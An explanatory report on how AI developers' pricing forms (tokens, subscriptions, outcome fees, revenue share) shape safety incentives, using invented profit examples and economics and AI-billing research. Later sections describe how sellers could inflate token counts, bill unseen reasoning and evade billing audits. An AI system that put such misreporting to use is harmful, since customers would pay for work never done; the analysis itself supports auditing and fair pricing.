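# How payment by tokens, subscriptions, outcomes or revenue share affects AI developers' safety incentives

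## How AI developers are paid and which safety decisions payment can affect

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models and sell access to them. A software company usually pays for each piece of text that a model reads or writes, while a private user pays a monthly fee. Some businesses pay only when the AI finishes a defined job. A developer can also ask for a percentage of what a customer earns with the AI, or for part ownership of the customer's business.

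The form of payment matters for safety because it determines how much of the cost of precautions the developer bears. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, stops halfway through a task to ask a person whether it should delete some files. A developer that charges by the amount of text loses little from the pause, but one paid only for finished work may lose the whole fee.

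Economists have formal models of such effects, and hospitals, schools and aircraft-engine makers have long experience with similar contracts. AI companies publish many of their prices and some of their safety practices, but there is little direct evidence that a change in pricing altered a developer's safety work. Even when both change at once, the timing does not show that one caused the other. For example, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its Astra model and tightened the model's safeguards against hacking in the same release.

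### Forms of payment

Under per-token pricing, the customer pays a fixed price for each token the model reads and each token it writes. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word. OpenAI bills for three classes of tokens: input, which the customer sends; cached input, which the model has already processed and OpenAI has stored for reuse; and output, which the model writes. To calculate the bill, OpenAI multiplies the number of tokens in each class by the price for that class and adds the results.

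Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest public models, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. A request that sends 20,000 new tokens and gets 2,000 back therefore costs 24 cents, with 16 cents for input and 8 cents for output. If the model has already processed those 20,000 tokens, rereading them from the cache costs less than half a cent. Agents benefit most from this discount because they reread the growing record of their work at every step. Some developers also charge more for long requests. In OpenAI's September 2026 price list, input for GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens in short requests and $20 in long ones.

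Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic bills that reasoning at the output price, even though the customer may never read it. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, from the customer-support software company eesel, argues that the bill depends more on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, than on the choice of model.

Many customers who pay per token buy credits in advance, and each request draws down their balance at the usual token price. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, compared eight sellers of model access and found that OpenAI and Anthropic require prepayment, while the other six bill afterwards. "Credit" can also mean a unit that the seller defines by deciding how many each job consumes. Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent*, the pricing page of the customer-service company formerly called Intercom, lists extra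 credits for one of its tools at one cent each, and complex jobs use more of them than simple ones. Gupta points out that a seller can raise the real price of a job by charging more credits for it while keeping the published price of a credit the same.

A flat subscription is a fixed periodic fee, usually with a cap on usage. Anthropic's Max plan for individuals costs $100 a month, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, and allows five times as much use as the cheaper Pro plan, both in every five-hour window and in every week. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan* put Pro at $20 a month in May 2026. Below the cap, each extra request uses the developer's computing time but brings in no extra revenue. Subscribers who reach the cap can buy usage credits, and then they pay for what they use. Anthropic's plan comparison lists other mixtures of flat and metered payment: Pro subscribers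 can reach the Fable models only through usage credits, and Max subscribers get $100 of credits each month for the API, the interface through which other software calls the models. The cost of heavy users is also relevant to the end of flat-rate plans for outside agents, which a later section covers.

Under outcome-based pricing, the customer pays a fee only when the AI achieves a defined result. Fin charges $0.99 per outcome, with a minimum of 50 outcomes a month. The most common outcome is a resolution, which Fin counts when the person asks for no further help after the agent's last answer. Fin charges nothing when the agent simply passes a conversation to the customer's staff, but it does charge $0.99 when the agent completes a procedure that the customer has set up to end with a person taking over. A contract can therefore include a fee for escalation, which means handing a task or decision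 to a person, if buyer and seller agree in advance which escalations count.

With a revenue share, the developer receives a percentage of the money a customer earns with the AI. At a hypothetical rate of 5 percent, an online shop with $1 million in AI-assisted sales would owe the developer $50,000. With an equity stake, the developer owns part of the customer's business, either instead of charging a fee or in addition to it. The stake's value depends on the customer's costs as well as its sales, so a lawsuit that cuts deeply into the customer's profits also hurts the developer as a shareholder, but it may not reduce a revenue share. Neither arrangement has a standard public price, and the parties negotiate terms case by case.

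### Developers and application vendors

Most outcome pricing so far comes from application vendors, companies that build a product on a developer's model and set their own prices. These vendors typically pay the developer for tokens and charge their customers for something else. eesel, for example, charges $299 a month for 500 answered tickets or chats, about 60 cents each, including the cost of the model. Suppose a vendor like this uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and an average ticket takes 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The developer then earns 12.5 cents per ticket, whether or not the answer is good. The vendor keeps the rest, less its other costs, so each additional token reduces its margin.

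Now suppose the vendor charges 99 cents per resolved ticket and nothing otherwise. If its agent hands a difficult case to a person, the vendor loses the 99 cents and still owes the developer 12.5 cents for tokens. The developer's income from that ticket does not change. The pressure to avoid handing cases over therefore falls on the vendor and reaches the developer only indirectly, for instance if vendors switch to whichever model resolves the most tickets. Arguments about how outcome pricing affects "AI companies" can easily attribute the vendor's incentive to the developer.

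The line between the two kinds of company is blurring from both sides. Salesforce (2026), the business-software company, agreed in June to buy Fin for about $3.6 billion, and its announcement described Fin's agent as running on the company's own model, Apex. A vendor with its own model takes both the cost of computing and the risk of an unpaid handover. Meanwhile developers are trying out the vendors' prices. OpenAI has begun to let some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, as reported in The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Ode, a joint venture between Anthropic and private equity firms that builds custom AI tools for businesses, is also seeking payment for results, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. (Anthropic's interest in Ode is not an equity stake in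 the sense used above, because Ode is the seller and not the customer.)

It is uncertain how far this will go. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, predicted that corporate technology teams would turn their attention to outcome-based pricing within 12 months, as Chang reported in *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes* (2026). Taylor has a stake in this prediction because he co-founded Sierra, which sells customer-service agents and charges by outcome. But The Information's *How Salesforce Is Overhauling the Way It Charges for AI* also describes established software firms shifting from subscription fees to charges based on use and on whether the AI helps the customer's business.

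### What public price pages show

Gupta has made the most careful count of these practices. Gupta works at Stripe, a payments company, but did the study independently and left Stripe out of the sample. The core of the sample is 52 products from the 2026 Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each count twice, once for the API and once for the consumer app. Gupta added 14 cloud platforms and a separate group of nine products with unusual pricing that are not counted in the percentages. For each product, Gupta read the seller's price pages and documentation as they stood on September 16 and 17, 2026, and assigned one category based on the plan a typical self-service buyer would purchase.

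| How the seller charges | Products from the Forbes list |
| --- | --- |
| Subscription with a usage cap | 16 |
| Metered use, billed afterwards | 7 |
| Prepaid credits | 2 |
| Fee per user plus charges for extra use | 2 |
| Flat fee per user | 1 |
| Fee per outcome | 1 |
| No public pricing | 23 |

Capped subscriptions make up 16 of the 29 products with observable pricing, or 55 percent. The single outcome-priced product is Sierra's, and Sierra publishes no rate. The three outcome-priced products in the separate group (Fin, Salesforce's Agentforce and Zendesk's AI agents) also serve customer support. Gupta explains that outcome pricing is concentrated there because a contract can specify the outcome, since both sides can observe whether a support request ended and can audit the record afterwards. Few other jobs have such a clear event to bill for.

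The categories are less certain than they look in the table. Gupta designed them and did the primary coding alone. A second person recoded 15 of the study's 75 products and agreed on the category for 8 of the 11 that had observable pricing. All three disagreements concerned hybrids such as Notion, which charges per user and also sells credits for AI use. Gupta then recalculated the results under every combination of the defensible codes for nine borderline products. Capped subscriptions were the largest category in every case, with a share of 45 to 61 percent, so that finding looks reliable. Stripe has not yet approved the dataset's release.

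Missing prices are a bigger problem. Of the 23 products without public pricing, 12 direct visitors to book a demonstration or contact a salesperson, and outcome fees for large customers would be set in negotiated contracts. OpenAI's pilot, offered only to some major customers, would not appear on a public price page. None of Gupta's seven categories is a revenue share or an equity stake, so the study cannot show whether those are rare or just private. Gupta also cites two higher figures for outcome pricing, about 10 percent in a Bain & Company analysis of some 200 business-software companies and 24 percent in a survey of 148 startup founders, who could name more than one method. The populations differ too much for a direct comparison, but one product in 52 is best read as a minimum. The study also counts products rather than revenue, and one large contract for tokens may bring in more than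 several subscription apps together. Its sample mixes developers with application vendors.

### Four safety decisions

A safety measure is anything a developer does at a cost to make harm less likely, such as a check, a stopping rule or a filter. How a developer is paid could influence any of these measures, but the link is easiest to see in four decisions that directly affect revenue or costs.

The first safety decision is how much autonomy to give an agent, meaning how long it may work and what it may do before it stops or asks a person. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can work on engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subordinate agents. At that scale, a stopping rule can delay a lot of paid work, but a mistake can continue for a long time without one.

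Developers also decide which requests to refuse. Either the model itself or a separate safety filter may refuse a request, and some refusals are false positives, in which a harmless request is mistaken for a dangerous one. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's tighter safeguards may interfere with some legitimate security testing, EconoTimes reported. When a filter flags a question about biology or cybersecurity, Anthropic often switches from Fable 5.2 to a less capable model, so the customer still gets an answer.

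Misuse monitoring is the search for customers who use a model to do harm. It requires staff, computing power and records, and some customers do not want anyone to keep records. By default, Anthropic stores the inputs and outputs of its Fable models for 30 days so that it can monitor for safety. It is preparing a system to monitor data held in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is available, eligible customers can keep using Fable 5.2 with no data retention. The arrangement shows a developer weighing monitoring against business customers' demands, but not how much revenue was at stake or whether a different form of payment would have led to different terms.

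The fourth decision is whether to accept liability for harm. If an agent wipes a customer's database, the contract may make the developer pay, limit what it pays, or leave the whole loss with the customer.

Reputation, law, competition and a company's own values also drive all four decisions, whatever the form of payment. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, shows the effect of competition. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) read it as saying that the company would slow the development of frontier models only together with the rest of the industry. Changing from tokens to subscriptions would do little to reduce that competitive pressure.

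Payment can undermine safety in two ways, which call for different remedies. One is moral hazard, in which a seller can cut effort or raise costs because the buyer cannot see what it does. Suppose a seller bills a customer for 50,000 reasoning tokens on a task that needed only 20,000. At Fable 5.2's output price, the excess costs $1.20, and the customer cannot easily discover that those tokens were unnecessary. Competition limits this somewhat. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises the new models partly on their use of fewer output tokens, which reduces what a per-token seller earns on each task. Under a flat fee, the seller is instead tempted to do less work than the customer supposes.

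Third-party harm is harm to people who are neither the developer nor the paying customer. For example, a criminal might buy a subscription and use the model to break into a hospital's network, leaving patients without care. A clearer contract or a better measure of results would help against moral hazard, but it wouldn't help these patients, because the model did what the criminal paid for and the developer collected its fee. How much the developer expects the patients' loss to cost it depends on its liability share, the fraction of the harm it causes that it expects to pay for.

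## A simple model of when payment rewards safety

A developer's profit on a task is its revenue, minus the cost of computing, minus whatever it expects to pay for harm to outsiders:

profit = R − C − λH

Here R is expected revenue, C is the computing cost, H is expected third-party harm (the chance of harm times its size), and λ is the liability share. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, assume that AI companies maximise payment minus cost, R − C. They study the quality of the work the customer receives, so their model has no term for harm to anyone else.

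A safety measure can change all three terms. It raises profit if

(change in R) + λ × (harm avoided) > (change in C)

The form of payment affects only the change in revenue. Under a flat fee, revenue doesn't change. Under token pricing, it rises or falls with the amount of computing, and under outcome-based pricing, it rises or falls with the success rate.

### A worked example

Developers generally don't publish the cost, success and harm figures that a real calculation would need, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose an agent's task costs $1.00 in computing and succeeds 90 percent of the time. One task in a hundred does $200 of harm to an outsider, so the expected harm is $2.00 per task. Under token pricing, the developer charges twice its computing cost, or $2.00 per task. A flat subscription fee also works out to $2.00 per task. Under outcome-based pricing, the developer charges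 $2.50 per success, which averages $2.25 per task. For now, the developer pays for none of the harm, and customers buy the same number of tasks whatever happens.

Suppose the developer has the agent review its plan before acting. This check adds $0.20 in computing costs per task, raises the success rate to 92 percent and cuts the chance of harm to 0.4 percent. Expected harm falls by $1.20, six times the cost of the check. A developer paid by tokens bills another $0.40 for the computing, so it gains $0.20. Under a flat fee, it loses $0.20. Under outcome-based pricing, the two extra successes per hundred tasks bring in $0.05 per task, so it loses $0.15.

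Now suppose the developer instead adds an early stopping rule, under which the agent returns the task unfinished when it is unsure. The rule cuts computing by 30 percent and lowers the success rate to 88 percent and the chance of harm to 0.5 percent, so expected harm falls by $1.00. Under token pricing, the developer loses $0.60 of revenue and saves only $0.30 of computing. Under a flat fee, it keeps the whole saving, and under outcome-based pricing, it keeps all but $0.05 of it.

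| | Tokens | Flat fee | Per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit per task with neither measure | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.25 |
| Change in profit from the extra check | +$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.15 |
| Change in profit from the early stop | −$0.30 | +$0.30 | +$0.25 |

So token billing favours safety measures that use tokens and penalises those that save them, and the other two forms do the reverse. Both measures are worth having if we count everyone's costs and benefits. The early stop loses two successes in every hundred tasks but saves $1.30 per task in computing and harm, so it is worthwhile unless a success is worth more than $65 to the customer.

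Gains and losses are divided differently when an application vendor stands between the developer and the customer. Suppose the vendor collects $2.50 per success and buys tokens from the developer for $2.00 per task, leaving it an initial profit of $0.25 per task. The extra check adds $0.40 to the vendor's token bill and $0.05 to its income, turning that profit into a $0.10 loss, while the developer earns $0.20 more. The early stop raises the vendor's profit by $0.55 and lowers the developer's by $0.30. Because the vendor pays twice what the computing costs to produce, it has a stronger reason to avoid checks and stop early than a developer that charged for outcomes itself.

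### What would change the decision

A higher outcome fee makes success more valuable, so it can pay for the extra check. The check adds two percentage points of success and costs $0.20, so the developer breaks even on it at a fee of $10. Above $15, the early stop loses money because the two points of success it gives up are worth more than the $0.30 of computing it saves. The developer has a financial reason to adopt both only when the fee is between $10 and $15. Fin charges 99 cents for a resolved support request, far below that range. At that price, two points of success bring in about two cents, so the developer would need some other reason to add a check that costs more.

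The effect of a higher fee can also be abrupt. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) model a seller that is paid a share of the output's value and secretly chooses which AI model to run and how many tokens to use. They find that the seller switches from one model to the other at a threshold share. A small increase in the share might therefore leave the model unchanged, and the customer might wrongly conclude that payment doesn't affect the choice. However, they analyze output quality, and a better model does not necessarily do less harm to outsiders.

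Liability can give a developer the same incentive as a fee. Under a flat fee, the extra check costs the developer $0.20 and avoids $1.20 of harm, so it is profitable once the developer is liable for more than about 17 percent of the harm. Under outcome-based pricing the threshold is 12.5 percent, because revenue from the additional successes covers part of the cost. A developer paid by tokens adopts the check without any liability but must be liable for 30 percent of the harm before it adopts the early stop.

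If developers were liable for all of the harm, they might make the right choice under every form of payment. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for an employee who approves an AI agent's work. If the fine for approving a defect, multiplied by the chance of an audit, equals the damage from the defect, the employee checks as much as someone who took the full damage into account. The proof assumes that the employer can collect the fine and that the rest of the employee's pay doesn't vary with the amount of checking.

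A flat fee satisfies that last assumption, but token billing does not. A fully liable developer that sells tokens at twice their cost would profit from a check that used $1.00 of computing to avoid only $0.10 of harm. The customer would pay $2.00 for the check, so the developer would gain $1.00 on the tokens and $0.10 in avoided liability. Full liability therefore corrects the developer's choices under a flat fee, but under token billing it can still leave too many checks and too few early stops. Developers often bear much less than full liability, because the law and their own assets limit what they pay.

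### Customers, competitors and reputation

The example assumed that customers buy the same number of tasks whatever the price. Suppose instead that they buy fewer when the price rises. A developer that charges twice its cost keeps half of what customers spend as profit, so the extra check raises its total profit only if total spending rises. The check raises the price of a task by 20 percent, from $2.00 to $2.40, so the developer gains nothing if customers buy a sixth fewer tasks. The early stop lowers the price by 30 percent, so it doesn't reduce total profit if customers buy at least 43 percent more tasks.

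The incentive reverses when the price elasticity of demand exceeds one, meaning that a 1 percent price rise cuts purchases by more than 1 percent. Estimates fall on both sides of one. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, found elasticity below one overall, although hobbyists and automated software pipelines were very sensitive to cost. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) cites a short-run estimate of just above one by Demirer, Fradkin, Tadelis and Peng. That estimate covers open-source models, which several companies may sell, so it may partly reflect customers switching sellers. Both papers study token prices rather than the length of tasks, and customers may notice a longer task less than a higher listed price.

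Large customers have nonetheless begun to notice their bills. According to Workday's *How Enterprise AI Pricing Outgrew its Token Phase*, Uber spent its annual AI budget in the first few months of the year and stopped encouraging heavy use, while Microsoft gave its engineers individual token budgets and made a cheaper model the default. (Workday sells business software and has an interest in how companies buy AI.) Such budgets give users a reason to cut useful checks as well as waste.

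A simulation by Xu and colleagues shows how hard it can be to cut wasted tokens without also cutting useful work. They had one AI model play an employee supervising a coding agent, and told it either to keep the work going or to get a correct result cheaply. On SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair bugs from real software projects, the thrifty instructions cut the agent's tokens from about 21,100 to 9,400 per task. Overall success barely changed, from 48.8 to 48.2 percent, but on the hardest tasks it fell from 39.8 to 25.0 percent. In one pair of runs, both agents produced a working repair right away, and the longer conversation used about 26,000 tokens on needless review. In another pair, both first repairs were wrong. The thrifty employee accepted the wrong repair, while the more persistent one asked about compatibility with existing code, which led to a correct repair.

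The researchers prescribed these behaviours, so the experiment does not show that token billing produces long conversations. When they gave the employee only the goal, without rules about when to continue, the difference in efficiency was small and could have been due to chance. But the hard tasks reveal an assumption in the worked example, where stopping early reduced harm because the agent stopped when it was unsure and gave the task back. An agent that stops because faulty work looks finished also saves tokens, but it may leave the harm in place.

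Competition between developers weakens the token incentive by narrowing the margin on each token. If the price fell from twice the computing cost to 10 percent above it, the extra check would earn the developer $0.02 instead of $0.20, and the early stop would cost it $0.03 instead of $0.30. At a price equal to cost, neither would affect its profit. *How should AI be priced?*, an interview from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes that price as efficient but explains that profit-seeking firms usually offer heavy users a lower average price per token. If the discount applies to the last tokens they buy, the incentive to add checks is weakest for those customers. A shortage of chips also weakens the token incentive, because a developer that stops one task early can sell the spare computing to somebody else.

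Under a flat fee, price competition does not strengthen the incentive to run the extra check, because the check costs $0.20 whether the fee is $2.00 or $1.20. Under outcome-based pricing, competition weakens the incentive, because a lower fee makes each added success worth less to the developer and is further from the $10 fee at which the check pays for itself. Competition could also determine which form of payment survives. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen suggest that payment for computing may remain dominant if developers compete mainly on performance. If a few developers instead charge close to monopoly prices, only customers with enough bargaining power would get outcome-based terms.

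Reputation can give developers an incentive that the contract lacks. If each failed task costs a developer $10 in profit because customers leave, the extra check breaks even under a flat fee for the same reason that it does under a $10 outcome fee. Losing customers after failures therefore gives every form of payment some of the properties of outcome-based pricing. Harm to outsiders costs the developer business only if customers learn of it and connect it with the model. Losing about $33 in future profit per harmful incident would have the same effect as the 17 percent liability share that makes the check worthwhile under a flat fee.

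### Safety work done before the sale

Some safety work happens once, before a developer sells the model, and adds nothing to the customer's token count. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this case. A single developer decides how much safety data to train its model on, then bargains over fees with several competing businesses that use it. Those businesses bear the full cost of accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The developer still invests in safety because the businesses will pay more for a model that causes them fewer losses.

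Tsoy compares a fee per token with a "subscription" in which the business pays for usage at cost plus a fixed sum. Unlike the flat subscriptions described earlier, this one still charges for each additional token. The developer invests more in safety under the subscription. A per-token fee above cost raises the business's cost per unit of output, so the business produces less and loses sales to its rivals. Each dollar of token fees therefore reduces the business's profit by more than a dollar, and it agrees to pay less in total. A rough calculation from Tsoy's formulas puts the developer's return on a given safety investment about 14 percent lower under token fees when five competing businesses sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), and about 34 percent lower when the products are close substitutes (0.9).

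Token pricing may therefore encourage a developer to add checks to each task while discouraging it from training a safer model, because customers pay for the tokens that a check uses but not directly for the training. Anyone who claims that one form of payment is "better for safety" should specify which kind of safety work they mean.

In an extension of Tsoy's model that covers only token fees, shifting part of the existing liability from the businesses to the developer doesn't change safety investment. Only the fees rise, because the developer passes on its new costs. When developers and vendors can bargain this freely, λ in the profit condition is best read as the combined share of harm that they expect to pay for. Adding to the liability that the businesses already carry raises safety investment if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it may lower investment by reducing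 the total profit that developers and vendors make.

In Tsoy's model, competition among developers mostly reduces fees and leaves investment unchanged, provided that customers find it costly to switch, though Tsoy covers this only in a brief extension. The model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that AI doesn't let one business drive its rivals out of the market. Its main limitation here is that the developer gains from preventing an accident only if someone in the supply chain would have paid for it, so harm that falls entirely on outsiders doesn't affect the fee.

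### Effort that the contract does not measure

Contracts that pay for success can also draw effort away from work that the payment doesn't measure, a problem economists first studied in ordinary jobs. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses the debate over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers can spend their time on the basic skills that tests cover or on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which tests mostly miss. A bonus for test scores encourages teachers to work harder on the basics, because they give up some of the bonus with every hour they spend on anything else. Factory workers paid by the piece face a similar choice, and may sacrifice quality for quantity or neglect the machines they share.

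Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for the measured activity when the other activity is impossible to measure:

bonus = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured activities. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each activity becomes harder as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much harder one becomes when the worker does more of the other. The worker's dislike of risk (r) and the noise in the measure (σ²) both lower the bonus. If the activities compete for the same time, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus shrinks. It can fall to zero or below, even though the measured activity is valuable. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best bonus grows.

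For an AI agent, the measured activity would be completing tasks and the unmeasured one avoiding harm. A higher outcome fee encourages the extra check in the worked example, which helps with both, but discourages the early stop, which avoids harm by giving up some successes. Whether outcome-based pricing damages safety therefore depends partly on which kind of precaution is more common in practice, and that cannot be determined from the theory.

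Holmstrom and Milgrom also show when a fixed payment is best. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. They assume the job is worthless to the homeowner without some of this unmeasured care. Any bonus for speed would lead the contractor to spend no time on care, so the best contract has no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. They offer this as one explanation of why contracts seldom reward timely completion in home renovation but often do in commercial building, where the work is more standard and buyers can inspect it.

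This result supports flat fees in AI only if developers, like the contractor, will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the customer wishes. A person may do this because they take some pleasure in careful work. A developer pays for computing from the first token, so under a flat fee it saves money by leaving out the extra check. It will spend the money only if its values, its reputation or the law give it another reason. The result also depends on the homeowner wanting to protect the unmeasured part of the job, which the homeowner does because they benefit from it. A customer whose agent harms strangers may see no reason to accept a weaker success fee to protect them. The argument therefore applies more directly to moral hazard than to third-party harm.

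Their analysis of job design suggests another remedy. They find that an employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the hardest in another, and attach stronger incentives to the first. A customer buying AI services could likewise pay one company for completed tasks and another a fixed fee to look for harm. The checking company would then lose no income by stopping a task.

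Even a contract that rewards only one kind of work can go wrong if it measures that work imperfectly. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that contracts that pay for something other than the employer's goal generally fail to produce the best possible effort, even when the worker is indifferent to risk. In the paper's model, the worker sees the circumstances before acting and puts effort where it will improve the measure. The quality of a measure therefore depends on whether effort improves the measure and the goal in the same circumstances, which may not be the case even if the measure tracks the goal closely on average.

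In another invented example, an agent handles billing questions and requests that involve a stranger's personal data, and a check costs $0.20 for either. On a billing question, the check raises the chance of a recorded success by four percentage points and avoids $0.10 of harm. On a data request, it leaves recorded success unchanged and avoids $5.00 of harm. At a fee of $10 per success, the check brings in $0.40 on a billing question and nothing on a data request, so the developer runs it only on billing questions, where it prevents less harm. Doubling the fee would make those checks more profitable but still give the developer no reason to check data requests. Deducting from the fee for each confirmed harm would give the developer a reason to check them, and would have the same effect in the profit condition as a higher liability share.

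## Payment per token: longer outputs and hidden quality choices

The worked example assumed that a developer bills for exactly the tokens a task used. Customers have to trust that this is true, because they receive only an answer and a token count. They don't see how the seller split the text into tokens, how the model reasoned before answering, which model ran, or whether the seller did anything to lengthen the answer. A seller who charges per token can profit from each of these.

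The seller may not be the company that trained the model. For example, OpenAI sells access to its GPT models directly, and third-party services also resell that access. So far, the evidence of suspicious billing comes from such services, not from developers selling their own models.

### The same text, more tokens

A model's vocabulary contains whole words, parts of words and single characters, so there are usually several ways to split a text into tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The seller could report four tokens instead ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and charge twice as much. The customer sees the same word, and the seller's computing cost stays the same because the model only generated two tokens.

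One remedy is to make sellers disclose the probability the model gave to each possible next token. Many services let the model choose only from the likeliest candidates, for example the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 95 percent. If a reported token falls outside that set, the customer can show that the model didn't produce it. Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that would pass this check is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

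A dishonest seller doesn't need the longest split, though, because any longer one that passes brings in extra money. One test used a simple method of finding such splits on 600 prompts from a public chatbot site. With a small Llama model, a seller could overcharge by up to 11.2 percent when the candidate set covered 99 percent of the probability, 1.8 percent at 95 percent coverage, and 0.28 percent at 90 percent. The researchers had set the model to vary its word choice more than usual, which makes unusual splits easier to pass off as real. Disclosure can therefore nearly eliminate the overcharge under some settings, but not all. Developers also have a commercial reason not to disclose the probabilities, since competitors could learn from them. A seller willing to misreport tokens could misreport probabilities too.

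Velasco and colleagues prefer to remove the incentive by charging per character. They prove that when an output's price is the sum of its tokens' prices, the seller gains nothing from misreporting only if each token's price is the sum of its characters' prices. "Damascus" then costs the same however the seller splits it into tokens. To convert an existing price, the seller multiplies it by the average number of tokens per character. If tokens averaged four characters, Claude Fable 5.2's output price of $40 per million tokens would become $10 per million characters.

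The seller's margin would then vary from one answer to the next, because computing costs still depend on tokens. In the researchers' tests with the Llama model, a seller with a margin of 20 to 60 percent under token pricing still made a profit on 92 to 94 percent of answers after switching to pricing by character. Losses tended to come from answers with few characters per token, such as those in languages other than English. The theorem allows different prices for different characters, so a seller could charge more for some scripts.

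Pay-per-character pricing has two larger gaps. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a seller could still make the model wordier, and customers cannot count characters in reasoning they never see.

A developer can also openly change how it splits text into tokens. When Anthropic moved customers from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, it kept the price per token but introduced a new tokenizer, the software that splits the text. Anthropic told customers that the same input could become 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, and said that the change improved how the model processes text. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville found that costs rose by 12 to 27 percent for customers of the routing service OpenRouter who had switched models, except on short prompts. The Decoder's *First token counts reveal Opus 4.7 costs significantly more than 4.6* cites a developer who measured 1.47 times as many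 tokens for technical documentation, which is above Anthropic's range. Anthropic announced the change, so this was not misreporting, but the price of a given text rose while the advertised price stayed the same. Under pay-per-character, Anthropic would have had to raise the advertised price to collect the extra money.

### Auditing the count

An outside auditor could look for misreporting without changing the form of payment. Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, proposed such an audit in October 2025. The auditor sends the seller a series of prompts and receives answers with their reported tokens. For each answer, the auditor uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would normally take to write that exact text. The auditor then updates a running score, which starts at 1:

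new score = old score × (1 + λ × (reported tokens − expected tokens))

The weight λ determines how strongly each answer counts. If the seller is honest, the differences average zero and the score does not tend to rise. The auditor flags the seller when the score passes 20, which happens to an honest seller at most 5 percent of the time. Ignoring random variation, with the λ of 0.07 the researchers used for a Llama model, adding three tokens to every answer would multiply the score by about 1.21 each time and push it past 20 after about 16 answers. Adding only one token would take about 45 answers.

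In the experiments, the audit caught dishonest sellers within about 70 answers and flagged no honest ones in 150 audits for each of three models. The sellers were simulated, though, and the auditor had access to the models' probabilities. An auditor could realistically get these for models that anyone can download, but a proprietary model's developer would have to cooperate or be compelled by a regulator. The researchers point to a provision of the EU's AI Act that gives authorities access to the source code of high-risk systems when other tests have proved insufficient, but checking bills for ordinary chatbots would go well beyond that.

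Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later found in *Token Inflation* that a dishonest seller could pass this audit and two others and still overcharge, because all three rely on evidence the seller controls.

Signed records are a possible answer. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which sellers sign a receipt for each model call and an auditor compares the receipts with the bill. This is especially useful for agents, because one instruction can trigger many calls through several companies, and a bill may count one genuine receipt twice and leave out another. The system kept throughput between 94.4 and 107.4 percent of normal and added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, so overhead is not a serious obstacle. Its guarantees hold only if the underlying records are authentic. Even then, a correct receipt for 50,000 reasoning tokens doesn't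 show that the task needed them.

### Paying for reasoning that nobody sees

Customers using Anthropic's Claude 4 models see only a summary of the reasoning they pay for, according to the company's documentation, so the billed token count doesn't match the visible text. Anthropic cites preventing misuse as a reason for showing only summaries, but this safety measure also makes it harder for customers to judge whether they needed the reasoning. Google also charged for the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to an answer in its developer forum, *Are the thinking tokens counted in the output price for 2.5 Flash?*

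A seller can profit from this without misreporting anything. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) describes sellers that compete for customers and choose how much their models reason. In one example, a seller can run its model with short or long reasoning and charges 25 percent more than its computing cost. The customer values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents.

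| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Computing cost | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| Seller's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |
| Customer's benefit after paying | $1.09 | $0.55 |

The only rival can offer the customer a benefit of at most about 38 cents, so the customer stays with the first seller whether it uses short or long reasoning. The first seller chooses long reasoning, which quadruples its profit but leaves the customer and seller together 35 cents worse off. If a stronger rival could offer a benefit of more than 55 cents, the first seller would have to return to short reasoning to keep the customer.

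The researchers also ran experiments with open models on mathematics, science and general questions. They found the market to be up to 19 percent inefficient, measured against the highest total benefit it could have given buyers and sellers. They propose an auction in which sellers bid on price and expected quality, which is related to the quality-based contracts covered in a later section.

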